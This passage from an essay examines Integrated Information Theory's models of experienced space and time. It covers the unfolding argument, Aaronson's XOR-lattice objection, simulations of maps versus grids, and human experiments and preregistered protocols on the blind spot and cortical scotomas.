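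The conclusion follows only if an explanation must supply a separate item for each felt relation, and critics can reasonably reject that requirement. The wiring and the rules of the units already fix every distance in the row. The Φ-structure comes entirely from the table of probabilities, so it contains no information that the table lacks. Tononi and Boly accept this, but they hold that the unfolded structure is what actually exists and that the physical substrate is only a "folded" summary of it. The calculations can't test that claim about existence. A reader can accept every number in both papers and still think that links between neighbours explain the layout of the visual field.

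Barrett and colleagues call this more cautious position "weak" IIT. It only looks for measures that help to explain features of experience in particular experimental settings, whereas "strong" IIT identifies experience with the theory's mathematical structures everywhere. On the weak reading, the model of space could still help to explain why changing the links between neurons changes how far apart two points look. It would not explain why there is any feeling of space, and it would leave open whether grids outside brains have one. Barrett and colleagues regard the accounts of space and time as potential links between neural wiring and experience.

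Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, find a tension in the strong version. IIT starts from experience and defines the physical by what a conscious observer can establish, but then uses the physical to explain experience. If the physical is constructed from within consciousness, it is unclear which is meant to explain the other.

Tononi and Boly answer that "exist" has two senses, one subjective and one operational, but that there are not two domains. This removes the circle, but it also means that explaining a feeling is redescribing it in terms that other people can check. Such a redescription would be valuable, but it doesn't seem enough to answer the question in both papers' titles, why space or time feels the way it does.

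Signorelli and colleagues also object to how IIT describes experience. They argue that introspection combined with reasoning is a superficial method for a theory that puts experience first, and that IIT's proponents have ignored decades of work on joining the careful study of experience to biology and mathematics. The second charge is too sweeping, since Comolatti and colleagues cite both Husserl and Francisco Varela, a founder of that line of work. The first charge is stronger. It is aimed mainly at the axioms, but it applies at least as well to spots and moments, because the same researchers who described the night sky in terms of overlap, union and inclusion then looked for all three in a network. It would be much better to compare the network with a description from people who had never heard of the model.

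Another difficulty is that the same relations can hold among things that feel quite different, or that feel like nothing. The calendar is the simplest case. Under IIT, the months do not act on one another and do not form a complex, so their relations exist only for the people who use them. But this answer also limits what the two matches can explain. The complex explains why there is a feeling at all, and the arrangement of distinctions and relations explains at most why the feeling is of space and not of something else.

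Pitch shows why even this is uncertain. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that the auditory cortex may contain many directed rows side by side, one for each band of sound frequencies, with links between the rows. If those links are equally strong in both directions, the array is an ordinary grid from low frequencies to high ones, and according to the theory the range of pitch should feel extended, as space does. We do talk about high and low notes, and two notes can seem far apart. But two stars have a stretch of dark sky between them, with a left part and a right part, and it is hard to find anything like that between the two notes of a chord. IIT's defenders could reply that pitch is more like space than we notice. They could also reply that the links between the rows will turn out to differ from those in the visual cortex, which anatomists could check.

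## Networks that behave alike and lattices that do nothing

If experienced space is a Φ-structure, it depends on how a system's units affect one another, not on what the system does with its inputs. Two systems could then perform the same function even if only one of them experiences space, and a system with no function could experience a great deal of space. Tononi's group accepts both consequences. Some critics think the first makes the theory untestable, and others think the second refutes it.

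### Two ways to steer an eye

In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso and colleagues simulated two small systems, a grid and a map, that turn a model eye towards a light. Each has seven receptors as its retina, seven units as its brain and four muscle units that pull the eye left or right. Every receptor feeds one brain unit with a weight of 0.4, and every brain unit links to itself with a weight of 1. In the grid, neighbouring brain units also link to each other with a weight of 0.075. The map lacks these links but is otherwise the same. In both systems, a light to one side activates brain units on that side, the muscles pull unequally, and the eye turns until the light falls on the middle receptor.

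The two systems behave almost identically. In 2,000 runs of each, with the light starting at the edge of view, the eye typically centred it within 50 time steps, and the median paths looked the same. The researchers also let a target wander at random for 200 steps, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often each active receptor occurred with each pattern of muscle activity. The counts for the grid and the map had a correlation of 0.97. Standard methods of neuroscience don't distinguish the two systems either. In both, a dot drifting across the retina activates the brain units in order, and when a brain unit is active, the probability that its receptor was active one step earlier is about 85%.

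Their Φ-structures have little in common. The grid specifies one structure of 79 distinctions, seven of them from single units, 11 from pairs and the rest from larger sets. The map specifies seven separate structures of one distinction each, because nothing connects its units. Grasso and colleagues conclude that a grid can account for the extendedness of space, whereas a map has no experience of space. They liken the grid to the visual cortex and the map to the pretectal nuclei, clusters of cells below the cortex that help control the eyes.

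The two systems match so well because the links between neighbours are weak, but they don't match exactly. With the published weights, an inactive unit has a 9% chance of switching on at the next step when light falls on its receptor, or 20% if one of its neighbours in the grid is already active. Grid units therefore respond a little sooner, and they also stay active a little longer. With enough trials, an experimenter could tell the two systems apart by their behaviour alone.

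Weak links also produce weak distinctions. In a dark grid, the joint effect of units C and D has a value of about 0.0006, compared with 0.081 in the 2019 row of eight. The count of 79 does not reflect this, because even much weaker links would presumably give the same count.

The grid may not be a single entity either. Grasso and colleagues found that it is, but they used formulas older than IIT 4.0. Under the IIT 4.0 formulas, the same rough check that had the row of eight splitting up gives the dark grid a φs below 0.0001, compared with about 0.8 for a single unit. The grid would then split into seven complexes, like the map, unless the rest of a larger brain held it together.

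### Scrambling the wires

Grasso and colleagues use their comparison to make a prediction about a hypothetical rewiring of the system. The first receptor would drive the fourth brain unit, which would take over the first unit's links to the muscles. The other receptors and units would swap connections in the same way. Every receptor would still move the eye as before, but through a different brain unit.

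This makes no difference to the map, because its units have no order among themselves. In the grid, the links between neighbours now join units whose receptors lie far apart, which would slightly alter the timing of the eye's movements. According to IIT, the experience would change much more, because the order of places in felt space comes from the links within the grid. A dot moving smoothly across the retina would seem to appear at one random place after another, even though the eye would follow it almost as well as before.

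It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this. If the rewiring compensated for the eye muscles but not for speech, a person would follow the dot smoothly while describing it as jumping. But a theory that ties experience to function would predict the same description, because the brain areas behind speech would receive disordered signals. If the rewiring also compensated for speech, the person would describe smooth movement, and only someone who already accepted IIT would have reason to doubt the description.

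Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of the role it plays among inputs, outputs and other mental states. They can say that neither the map nor the grid sees anything, since turning towards a light is a tiny part of what seeing does for a person. Someone who sees two dots can also say which is higher, reach between them and imagine them closer together. A map would need extra machinery for each of these abilities, and a functionalist would expect a map with all that machinery to have the experience too.

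Grasso and colleagues think this would only lengthen the list of things the system does, without explaining why space feels extended. Tononi's group thinks the mistake here is to assume that science can and should give objective accounts only of objective properties, such as behaviour, and not of how an experience feels. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, the companion paper to *Of maps and grids*, is named after this mistake.

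### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used the possibility of equal behaviour to argue against IIT. Here "unfolding" means replacing a network that has feedback with one that has none, not computing a Φ-structure. For example, if two units, A and B, act on each other, the unfolded network has a separate copy of both for every time step. The first copy of A acts on the second copy of B, the second copy of B acts on the third copy of A, and so on. Influence now runs only forwards, yet after any fixed number of steps the last copies do what A and B would have done. The new network needs many more units, and its φs is zero.

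The argument has four premises. Science relies on physical measurements, which in research on consciousness rest on people's reports. For any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking inside them. What they find there cannot serve as a sign of consciousness, because they are still trying to find out how consciousness depends on the brain. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is false if the network without feedback can be conscious, and outside science if IIT's defenders insist that it cannot be.

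Their main example is an implant that replaces the brain's sound-processing areas. It has no feedback, but it sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the original tissue did. The patient still enjoys the sound of rain and says so. An implant for vision could work like the map, with extra circuitry to match the outputs of the grid it replaced. The patient would still say that a blank wall looks spread out. IIT implies that the feeling of spread would have changed or disappeared, and the patient could not notice the difference, because noticing it would change the report.

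The mathematics behind the second premise is sound. Doerig and colleagues relied on theorems showing that networks with or without feedback can approximate any function as closely as one likes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an exact example in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. A feedback network of four noisy units and a chain without feedback respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities after two steps, although the first has a φ of 0.28 bits and the second has zero. They also proved that, for any chosen delay, every network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that matches its response probabilities. Recording a single unit inside the network distinguishes the pair with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, but it doesn't show which of them has experiences.

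IIT's defenders therefore attack the other premises. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, objected that the argument comes from behaviourist and functionalist thinking. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they amended its statements to say, in effect, that two such systems are alike "except for consciousness", and they thought it fair, when comparing a human with a black box, to use what we know about the inside of the human.

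In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that we can validate a theory of consciousness only against our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Each of us knows that our reports go with experiences. Nobody has that assurance about the substituted network, so its matching reports don't count against the theory.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this undermines IIT's starting point. If experience could change completely while every report stayed the same, we could not trust reports about experience. IIT's axioms depend on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has to doubt its axioms.

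The fourth premise does seem too strict. Researchers can find out which brain features go with which experiences in people whose reports they have no reason to doubt, and then use those features to judge harder cases, such as a patient who cannot speak. This is ordinary scientific practice, and it would allow evidence for theories like IIT.

However, it would not favour IIT over functionalism. If weakening the links between neighbouring neurons made two dots look closer together, the person would say so, and that report would be a change in function. Experiments like this could show that the links matter to experience, but not that they would still matter if every report stayed the same, which is what Grasso and colleagues claim about maps and grids. That claim has to rest on how well IIT explains experience in general.

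Functionalists have a similar problem if they care about anything more than inputs and outputs. Global workspace theory, for example, says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Doerig and colleagues sketch a network without feedback that broadcasts this way, and conclude that the theory survives their argument. But a giant table of answers to every possible input would behave the same way, and Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that such a table contains a workspace.

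### A lattice that is more conscious than we are

An unfolded network behaves normally, but IIT counts it as unconscious. Doerig and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where they add a device with an enormous Φ to a network, followed by a stage that undoes whatever the device did to the signal. The network behaves as it did before, but by IIT's measure it is now far more conscious than a person. They took these devices from an exchange on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

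In his May 2014 post *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson used an early definition of Φ. To calculate it, one divides a system into two parts, A and B. To measure how much A affects B, one gives A random values, holds B fixed and calculates in bits how varied B's next state becomes. Adding the same measure from B to A gives the score for that division. Φ is the score for the weakest division, which is the one with the lowest score after dividing by the size of the smaller part. Without this adjustment, one could always get a low score by splitting off a single unit.

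Simple systems can have a very high Φ. One of Aaronson's examples multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of numbers, much as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do. Every group of outputs then depends on every group of inputs about as fully as possible, so the system has no weak point at which to divide it. With a long enough list, Φ exceeds any plausible value for a human brain. The parts don't all need to be directly connected to each other. In an "expander graph", each logic gate has perhaps three wires, but any group of gates feeds into a larger group, so this system has no weak point either.

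These examples run from input to output and then stop, and a one-way system has no integrated information under the later versions of IIT. Aaronson dealt with this in an update by repeatedly feeding the output back in as the next input.

Tononi answered with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quoted at length and discussed in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious, and added that even a flat square lattice of them would be. An XOR gate turns ON when an odd number of its inputs are ON, so changing any one input changes the output, whatever the other inputs are. An OR gate's output stays the same when one input changes if another is already ON.

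Suppose a million XOR gates form a square of 1,000 by 1,000, each linked to its nearest neighbours in both directions. Cutting the square in half severs about 1,000 links each way, and each link carries a full bit, so Φ is on the order of 1,000 bits. For square grids like this, Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates. In a single row of a million gates, a cut in the middle severs only one link each way, so Φ stays tiny however long the row is.

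### Which version of the theory

Tononi noted that Aaronson had not used IIT 3.0, then the latest version, but treated this as minor. IIT 4.0 has since made φs, not Φ, the test of whether a set of units is a complex.

The lattice can still count as conscious under IIT 4.0. Cutting the million gates in half makes the output of about 1,000 gates along the cut random, which loses one bit per gate. φs is therefore again on the order of 1,000, as long as each state of the lattice could have come from only one earlier state. Under the 2026 revision by Mayner and colleagues, however, a lattice of perfectly reliable gates has a φs of zero at the level of single gates, because it has only one possible next state. Real gates sometimes fail, so a physical lattice would have more than one.

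Another of Aaronson's complaints still applies even though the formula has changed. In his first example, every division tied for weakest but their raw scores differed greatly, so Φ had no definite value. He fixed this by making half of the outputs copies of the other half, which made the system less integrated but ensured that the division selected under the definition would have a high raw score.

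He and colleagues found that the newer φ is unstable for the same reason, because the formula chooses a cut by its loss per severed connection but gives the total loss as φ. In one network of four units, an arbitrarily small change in one unit's reliability drops φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33. They found 849 such discontinuities in 400 random networks. In the four-unit network, the same change left the selected set of units as it was and altered the Φ-structure by only 0.02%, so IIT would imply almost the same experience.

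### The blank wall and the rope

In his essay *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, Tononi argued that someone looking at a blank wall is aware at once of countless places, which of them lie to the left of others, and how far apart they are. Something physical has to specify all these relations through its causes and effects. A lattice can do this whether its elements are on or off, and in Tononi's view it creates space from within rather than merely representing it for an outside observer.

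Tononi argues from the grid in the viewer's cortex, and infers that a similar grid elsewhere would also have an experience of space. Aaronson joked that it may feel like something to see a wall without feeling like anything to be one, but this is an uncharitable reading of the argument. The inference is the weak point, because the cortical grid belongs to a brain that is conscious anyway and may help create the feeling of space only as part of that brain.

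Aaronson's better objection was that looking at a rope also gives a rich experience of places in order. So he asked why a lattice should be conscious when a row of gates isn't. He calculated the row's tiny Φ himself, and Tononi's essay had not mentioned it.

The computed models of 2019 and 2021 partly answer this. They show that a row also specifies relations of the right kind, so a structure doesn't need a second dimension to be spatial. They replace a general appeal to "relations" with particular distinctions whose overlaps put places in order. They also make it easier to state the claim about the lattice, which is that its experience would be bare extendedness, without colours, objects, thoughts or pain.

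But those models do not contain XOR gates. Their units mostly copy their own state and respond only slightly to their neighbours, so each unit has an effect by itself. If one input to an XOR gate is random, its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So in a lattice where every gate has several inputs, no single gate has any effect once the calculation replaces the other influences with noise. The smallest set of gates with an effect would be all the inputs to one gate. Neither paper addresses whether the resulting structure still has inclusion, connection and fusion throughout. The models also assume that experience is identical to structure, so they can describe what a lattice would feel if IIT were true, but they add no evidence that it feels anything.

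### What each side counts as evidence

Aaronson argues that a theory of consciousness must agree with common sense in clear cases before anyone should trust it in unclear ones. One clear case is that people are conscious and DVD players are not, or are at least much less so. He compares IIT to a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. We would reject the thermometer, because part of what we mean by "hot" is that boiling water is hotter than ice.

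Tononi replied that it was also once common sense that the sun goes round the earth. He wanted to test the theory on established facts about our own consciousness, for example that we lose it in dreamless sleep and that it depends on the cortex but not on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about four times as many neurons as the cortex. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, dated the same month, use this contrast to argue that listing the brain activity that accompanies experience is not enough.

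Aaronson saw a double standard. If we can't rely on intuition to say that a lattice is unconscious, how do we know that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own? A reader of his blog suggested the right answer, which is that people who lose their cerebellum report much the same experiences as before, so it evidently contributes little to their consciousness. IIT is supposed to identify the borders of the complex in a person's brain, so leaving out the cerebellum is a real success for it. But that success doesn't show whether a standalone lattice feels anything.

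Albantakis argues that any complete theory will count some very simple system as conscious, and that adding requirements just to avoid this result is unscientific. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection that, under the theory, his systems could be more conscious than a human being, without limit. He said it would be fine if they were slightly conscious.

A more promising defence is to question whether Φ alone can measure consciousness. Barrett and colleagues argue that a high Φ should not simply mean more consciousness, and that several measures should replace the single number. On such a view, a huge lattice might have an enormous but monotonous experience, which is easier to accept than its having a richer mental life than ours. However, IIT 4.0 still equates Φ with the amount of consciousness.

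In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, the slides of a talk, Aaronson (2019) still called IIT a failure, but he conceded that nobody has an independent "consciousness-meter" with which to calibrate the predictions of any theory of which systems are conscious. His own clear cases cannot fully replace one, because our confidence that a lattice feels nothing comes largely from the fact that it does nothing, and whether experience depends on what a system does is the point in dispute.

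## Experiments and clinical evidence on human vision

People can describe what they see, so human vision is better for testing IIT than a lattice of logic gates. If felt space is a Φ-structure, changing the connections between neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex should change how space feels. *INTREPID*, a University of Amsterdam web page about a project that tests the theory, states the strictest form of this prediction, that experience should change when the causal mechanisms change, "even if there is no change in their state".

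The last clause sets IIT apart from theories that tie experience to neural activity. It is also the hardest part to test, because a stronger link between two neurons usually makes each respond more to the other. Most of the human evidence bears on a weaker claim, that the links help shape felt space.

### Training with paired flashes

In *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, Song, Haun and Tononi (2017) tried to strengthen links between neurons in healthy people through Hebbian learning, in which neurons that repeatedly fire together become more strongly connected. They expected two places in the visual field to look closer together if the neurons for those places had stronger links.

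Thirty young adults looked at a central point while two dots, one above the other, flashed at the same time 6 degrees to the right of it. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) The dots flashed 275 times in each two-minute session, and each run had three sessions.

One dot was in the upper half of the visual field and the other in the lower half. In V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, the regions for the two halves adjoin, so direct connections can link them. V1 separates the corresponding regions in the next areas, V2 and V3. The researchers therefore expected the training to act mainly on V1.

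Before and after training, participants saw one pair of dots in the trained right half of the visual field and another in the untrained left half, both for a fifth of a second. They said which pair had the wider spacing, and the program adjusted the left pair to find the spacing at which the two looked equal. Each person completed seven runs, with the training dots between 3.2 and 5.6 degrees apart.

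After training, the dots on the right looked closer together. The average contraction was largest, at 3.5% (about 0.15 degrees), when the training dots were 4.4 degrees apart. It fell to 1.1% when the training dots were 1.2 degrees closer together or farther apart. Song and colleagues had expected an optimal spacing, because dots that are too close activate overlapping groups of neurons and dots that are too far apart have few direct links between their neurons.

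V1 varies in size from person to person, so the researchers also aligned each participant's results to the spacing that worked best for that person. The average contraction was 7.2% at the best spacing, 2.6% at spacings 0.4 degrees away and 0.8% at those 0.8 degrees away.

The 7.2% is probably too high. Picking the best of seven spacings for each person favours runs in which chance exaggerated the effect, and it would produce a peak in the average even if spacing made no difference. The peak is also suspiciously steep, since by the paper's own conversion 0.4 degrees is less than a millimetre of cortex, while the links extend over several millimetres. The 3.5% figure is much less open to this objection, and the data before alignment also show a peak, though with moderate evidence (p = 0.010).

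The contraction extended to places that had not flashed. The distance between the test dots looked 4.2% shorter when they were 0.4 degrees further out than the trained ones, and 3.6% shorter at 0.8 degrees. This would be expected if training had shortened a stretch of felt space, since any longer stretch that contains it should shrink too. However, these figures come from the same selected runs as the 7.2%. The outer dots were also less than a degree from the trained ones, so a local change at the trained places could have spread to them.

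### Other explanations for the contraction

Song and colleagues adapted their training from experiments in cats, where it strengthens links within V1. They could not confirm the same change in people because brain imaging is too coarse to show the links. They accept that the training might instead have altered the signals that reach the cortex from the eyes, or changed attention and feedback from frontal and parietal areas.

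The length of the links is also uncertain. Song and colleagues estimate that 4.4 degrees corresponds to about 12 millimetres of V1, which they place within the range reported for primates. Gilbert, Das and colleagues give a range of 6 to 8 millimetres for the long horizontal connections within a cortical area. If that range holds for human V1, no single link would span the best spacing, and a chain of shorter links would have to cover the distance.

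Adaptation can also change perceived distance. In *Repulsive Aftereffects of Visual Space*, Zimmermann (2023) had people view a pattern for a long time and then judge the distance between two dots. The distance looked shorter when both dots were inside the adapted area and longer when they were on either side of it. This effect doesn't fully explain the 2017 result. If the flashing dots adapted the area between them, the wider test pairs should have looked further apart, but they looked closer together.

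A broader alternative explanation is perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception through repeated exposure or practice. Song and colleagues reply that changes in incoming signals would not affect untrained places, and that neither those changes nor feedback would produce an optimal spacing. The second argument relies on the peak, which is the less secure part of their data.

Learning and stronger links are not necessarily competing explanations. *To See What's Right in Front of You*, from Neuroscience News, quotes a study that followed nerve fibres in the visual cortex while animals learned to detect contours. New branches sprouted and old ones disappeared in the regions corresponding to the trained part of the visual field. If the visual cortex only measures distances and passes on the results, changing its links could alter those measurements, and IIT would not be needed to explain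 the contraction.

Flashing the two dots at different times would be a useful control. If the contraction were just as large, that would cast doubt on the idea that neurons had to fire together. Song and colleagues tried delays of 8 to 217 milliseconds in pilot tests on three people, but did not report the results.

The prediction also does not follow directly from the computed model. The 2019 account defines the distance between two spots as the smallest spot that includes both. Slightly strengthening a link changes the φ values in the structure but need not change which spot that is. Predicting a contraction therefore requires a further rule that turns stronger relations into shorter felt distances.

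No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Visual space perception*, from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, describes a project with Haun and Tononi that combines Hebbian training with brain imaging, but reports no results.

### Anatomy, lesions and phosphenes

Haun and Tononi also cite evidence from anatomy and neurological patients. According to Song and colleagues, maps of the visual field take up more than a third of the human cortex. In these maps, nearby neurons respond to nearby places, and connections between neurons weaken with distance. Comolatti and colleagues add that such grids are found throughout the back of the cortex, where connections between areas join them into a dense three-dimensional lattice.

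This is roughly the wiring that the model of space requires, although links of 6 to 8 millimetres reach well beyond a neuron's nearest neighbours. But the wiring may exist for other reasons. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the long links help the brain separate parts of a scene and combine information from different places. The brain would need links for these tasks whether or not they make space feel extended.

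Damage to V1 on one side of the brain can remove the opposite half of the visual field, a condition called hemianopia. Patients are generally unaware of the loss in the first hours and days, and learn of it later through difficulties in daily life. Haun, Monai and colleagues (2026) use IIT to explain this unawareness in *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*. On this account, patients see no black or blurred region because the distinctions and relations that made up that part of their space no longer exist.

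The opposite account predicts much the same reports. If higher brain areas still represent the whole visual field, and things in the blind half fail to appear, patients will not feel that any space is missing. Their unawareness of the loss therefore cannot show whether the space has gone or only its contents.

Neglect is even harder to interpret. People with damage to one side of the brain, usually the right, may ignore things on the opposite side. After damage to the right side, for example, they may leave the food on the left half of a plate. Many researchers regard this as a failure of attention, partly because a prompt can sometimes make people aware of the neglected side again. Neglect often follows damage to the parietal lobe and can occur when V1 is intact. IIT can accommodate this by placing some of the relevant grids in parietal cortex, but theories in which higher areas produce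 felt space predict it more directly.

Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see phosphenes, flashes of light at particular places in the visual field, without any signal from the eye. But any theory in which the brain uses a map of the visual field can explain where the flashes appear. In normal cortex, a neuron's position in the map is tied to its connections with its neighbours, and only something like the scrambled wiring that Grasso and colleagues imagined would separate the two.

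Some people with a small scotoma, or blind region, near the centre of gaze report that shapes extending across it look compressed, an effect known as the "thin man" phenomenon. IIT predicts a contraction like this. However, Haun and colleagues know of only one earlier line of work that tried to assess how much space people experience across a cortical scotoma. It covered two patients, used only continuous vertical lines and made no full measurements. Safran and colleagues, who described the phenomenon in 1999, called it a sign of cortical plasticity, so reorganisation after the injury might cause the compression.

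### Three theories and one set of experiments

INTREPID is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agree on experiments and record their predictions in advance. It compares IIT, represented by a team led by Tononi, with two predictive processing theories. In predictive processing, the brain uses an internal model to predict its sensory input and corrects the model when the predictions fail.

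Karl Friston is the lead for active inference, which holds that conscious perception requires a person to sample the world to reduce uncertainty, for instance by moving the eyes or shifting attention. Cyriel Pennartz is the lead for neurorepresentationalism, which holds that felt space arises when both lower and higher brain areas combine retinal signals with information about eye and head position. Both theories allow the internal model to compensate for gaps in the input, so they predict that felt space will change little or not at all where the visual cortex has a gap.

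An experiment in mice comes closest to testing the strict form of IIT's prediction. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds the project, says that researchers will temporarily silence groups of neurons with light during a visual task to test whether inactive neurons contribute to consciousness. Silencing a neuron that is not firing changes it from inactive to inactivated, meaning unable to fire, without changing the activity at that moment. But a mouse cannot describe how space feels, so a change in its performance would need interpretation. The two human experiments on space ask people to compare distances and sizes.

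### Judging space across the blind spot

Each eye has a natural blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. The matching patch of V1 receives signals only from the other eye. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, researchers in Glasgow and Toronto reason that less visual cortex therefore serves the region of the blind spot, so IIT predicts that there may seem to be less space there.

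Participants wear red and green glasses so the researchers can show a stimulus to one eye at a time. An eye tracker stops a trial if the participant's gaze strays more than 2 degrees from the centre. The researchers keep the stimuli away from the blind spot's edges, because the brain tends to fill in the blind spot when something touches its edge, which could distort the participants' judgments.

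The experiment has three tasks, with 32 participants each. That is more participants than studies of the blind spot usually have, because the researchers expect that any effects may be small.

- In the distance task, participants see two pairs of dots one after the other, with a brief overlap, and choose the pair with the smaller gap. One of the pairs either spans the blind spot or lies above or below it.
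- In the area task, they adjust a circle at the centre of gaze until it looks as large as a dashed circle that either surrounds the blind spot or lies above it.
- In the motion task, a dot jumps through four positions beside or above the blind spot, and participants say which way its path curves. If space contracts towards the blind spot, a straight path beside it should look curved.

The theory leads stated in advance what they expected and how confident they were. In the table, "near eye" means the eye whose blind spot is in the tested part of the visual field, and their confidence is in brackets.

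| Theory | Apparent size, near eye | Apparent size, other eye | Precision, near eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Smaller (medium) | Smaller (low) | Lower (medium) |
| Neurorepresentationalism | Unchanged or slightly smaller (high) | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged or lower (medium) |
| Active inference | Unchanged (medium) | Unchanged (high) | Lower (medium) |

All three theories predict, with medium confidence, that precision will stay the same for the other eye, so their predictions differ mainly on apparent size. IIT's prediction about precision comes from general reasoning about how people make decisions when image quality varies, not from the theory itself.

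The comparison between the eyes is hard to reconcile with IIT. Both eyes remain open, and the patch of cortex keeps the same links to its neighbours whichever eye is shown the dots. If those links determine felt space, the contraction should be about the same for both eyes. Comparing the blind spot with places above and below it tests the theory better.

Earlier results give little reason to expect a large effect. In the 1990s, Srimant Tripathy, who is also part of the new project, and colleagues tested whether the visual system in effect joins the edges of the blind spot, which would make distances across it look much shorter. They found little or no distortion and concluded that some mechanism compensates for the gap.

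Those results do not rule out a small contraction, and IIT's supporters did not say how large an effect they expect. A small contraction would also fit neurorepresentationalism, whose prediction ranges from no effect to a modest one. "Modest" here means just reaching statistical significance, and whether an effect does so depends on the number of participants and trials as well as on how much space seems to shrink.

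The researchers plan to calculate how probable the results are under each theory's predictions. With this method, a precise prediction that turns out to be right counts for more than a vague one. But someone still has to decide how large a contraction to expect under IIT, and that choice could affect which theory the results support.

The team expected to have results by the end of 2025. No published results seem to have appeared by 6 December 2026.

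### Judging space across a damaged part of the cortex

A cortical scotoma provides a stronger test, because an injury has destroyed part of the cortex that IIT identifies with felt space. Haun and colleagues, who published their protocol in November 2026, are recruiting people with damage to the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, who can still see on opposite sides of their blind region. They aim to recruit 24 patients per group and a similar number of people without such damage.

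The best participants are people with a blind region near the centre of gaze and intact vision all around it. People who have lost a quarter of the visual field can also take part, but people with hemianopia cannot, because experimenters cannot place dots on both sides of their blind region.

The experimenter first maps the scotoma by moving a small flickering checkerboard outwards from the blind region until the patient sees it. The experimenter then chooses three test positions on each side of the scotoma and checks that the patient can see stimuli there clearly.

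In the main task, the patient sees one pair of dots with the scotoma between them and another pair in the healthy part of the visual field, then says which pair looked further apart. Each pair appears for about 0.4 seconds. The computer adjusts the spacing of the pair in the healthy part to find where the two separations look equal. If dots 10 degrees apart across the scotoma match dots 8 degrees apart in healthy vision, felt space across the scotoma has contracted by 20%. A second task uses three dots. A third, only for people whose scotoma is completely surrounded by healthy vision, uses a closed outline around the scotoma.

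The researchers will first classify each patient's result as a contraction, no shift or inconclusive. Contractions in most patients would favour IIT, no shift in most would favour active inference, and contractions in some patients but not others would favour neurorepresentationalism. None of the three theories predicts that space will look larger.

The measurements for a single patient may be less sensitive than Haun and colleagues suggest. They simulated an observer completing about 300 trials, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.038, or 3.8%. They conclude that they would detect a 6.3% shift 95% of the time. But a shift of that size is only about 1.65 standard deviations. The estimate would fall on the correct side of zero 95% of the time, but it would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level only about half the time. The shift would have to be about 12.5% to be significant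 95% of the time. A contraction as small as the 3.5% in the flash experiment would usually go undetected in an individual patient.

A mixed result would be hard to interpret. It might mean that the brain compensates only partly, as neurorepresentationalism suggests. But it could also reflect differences in the size and position of the injuries, because under IIT the loss of spatial experience should depend on which part of the cortex is missing.

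If precise measurements showed no contraction across a large, fully surrounded hole, IIT would be harder to defend. Its defenders might reply that grids in undamaged areas preserve some of the space. Song and colleagues had already suggested that higher visual areas specify a coarser space and V1 a finer one. Researchers would need to know exactly what each injury destroyed to assess that reply, but the protocol calls for reviewing brain scans only when they are available.

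A consistent contraction would count against active inference, at least as its supporters applied it here. Like the contraction after the flashes, it would also fit the simpler view that early visual cortex only measures distances. The comparison with healthy volunteers will matter too, because in patients who have lost a quarter of their visual field, the dots across the scotoma often lie on both sides of the vertical midline, while the comparison dots lie on one side. This difference alone might affect how far apart the dots look.

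When Haun and colleagues submitted the protocol, they had collected much of the patient data but were still recruiting. As with the blind spot, no results seem to have appeared by 6 December 2026.

### Predictions about time

No comparable experiment supports the account of time, but Comolatti and colleagues list several predictions. The most general is that the whole felt present depends on a single brief state of the right kind of grids. Kent and Wittmann argue in *Time consciousness* that it depends instead on integration over several seconds. It would be difficult to decide between these views by recording the brain, because even in IIT's model the delay line takes as long to fill as the present seems to last.

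The model also predicts that a grid with more units should support a proportionally longer present, other things being equal, and that the shortest moment a person can experience should match the interval at which the whole complex is most integrated. Nobody has calculated that interval for a brain.

The most striking prediction is that artificially activating units near the "now" end of a grid should make a person perceive something as happening now, while activating units near the "then" end should make it seem to have happened earlier. A person could then hear a note as having just passed without having heard it begin. A theory in which other brain areas simply decode a unit's position as a time would predict the same effects.

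The theory also predicts, much as it does for space, that changing the strength of the links between neurons or the neurons' excitability should alter the flow of time, regardless of how active the neurons are. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that such changes might explain why time seems to slow down or speed up with strong emotions, meditation or drugs, but their model has no quantity for the speed of the flow.

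To test most of these predictions, researchers would first have to find the grids. Comolatti and colleagues expect them in parts of the posterior cortex that specialise in sound, speech and music, probably in many areas at once. The grids would also have to belong to the main complex. Neurons outside it that keep track of time, such as those that control the body's daily rhythm, would contribute nothing to the feeling of flow. Comolatti and colleagues think the hippocampus is an unlikely location, partly because its anatomy differs from that of the posterior cortex. Damage to the hippocampus impairs memory for the order of events but does not seem to affect people's estimates of how long things last.

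Nobody has yet located a directed grid in the brain, so experimenters do not know which neurons to stimulate or which links to measure.

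## Whether grid-like chip layouts meet the conditions

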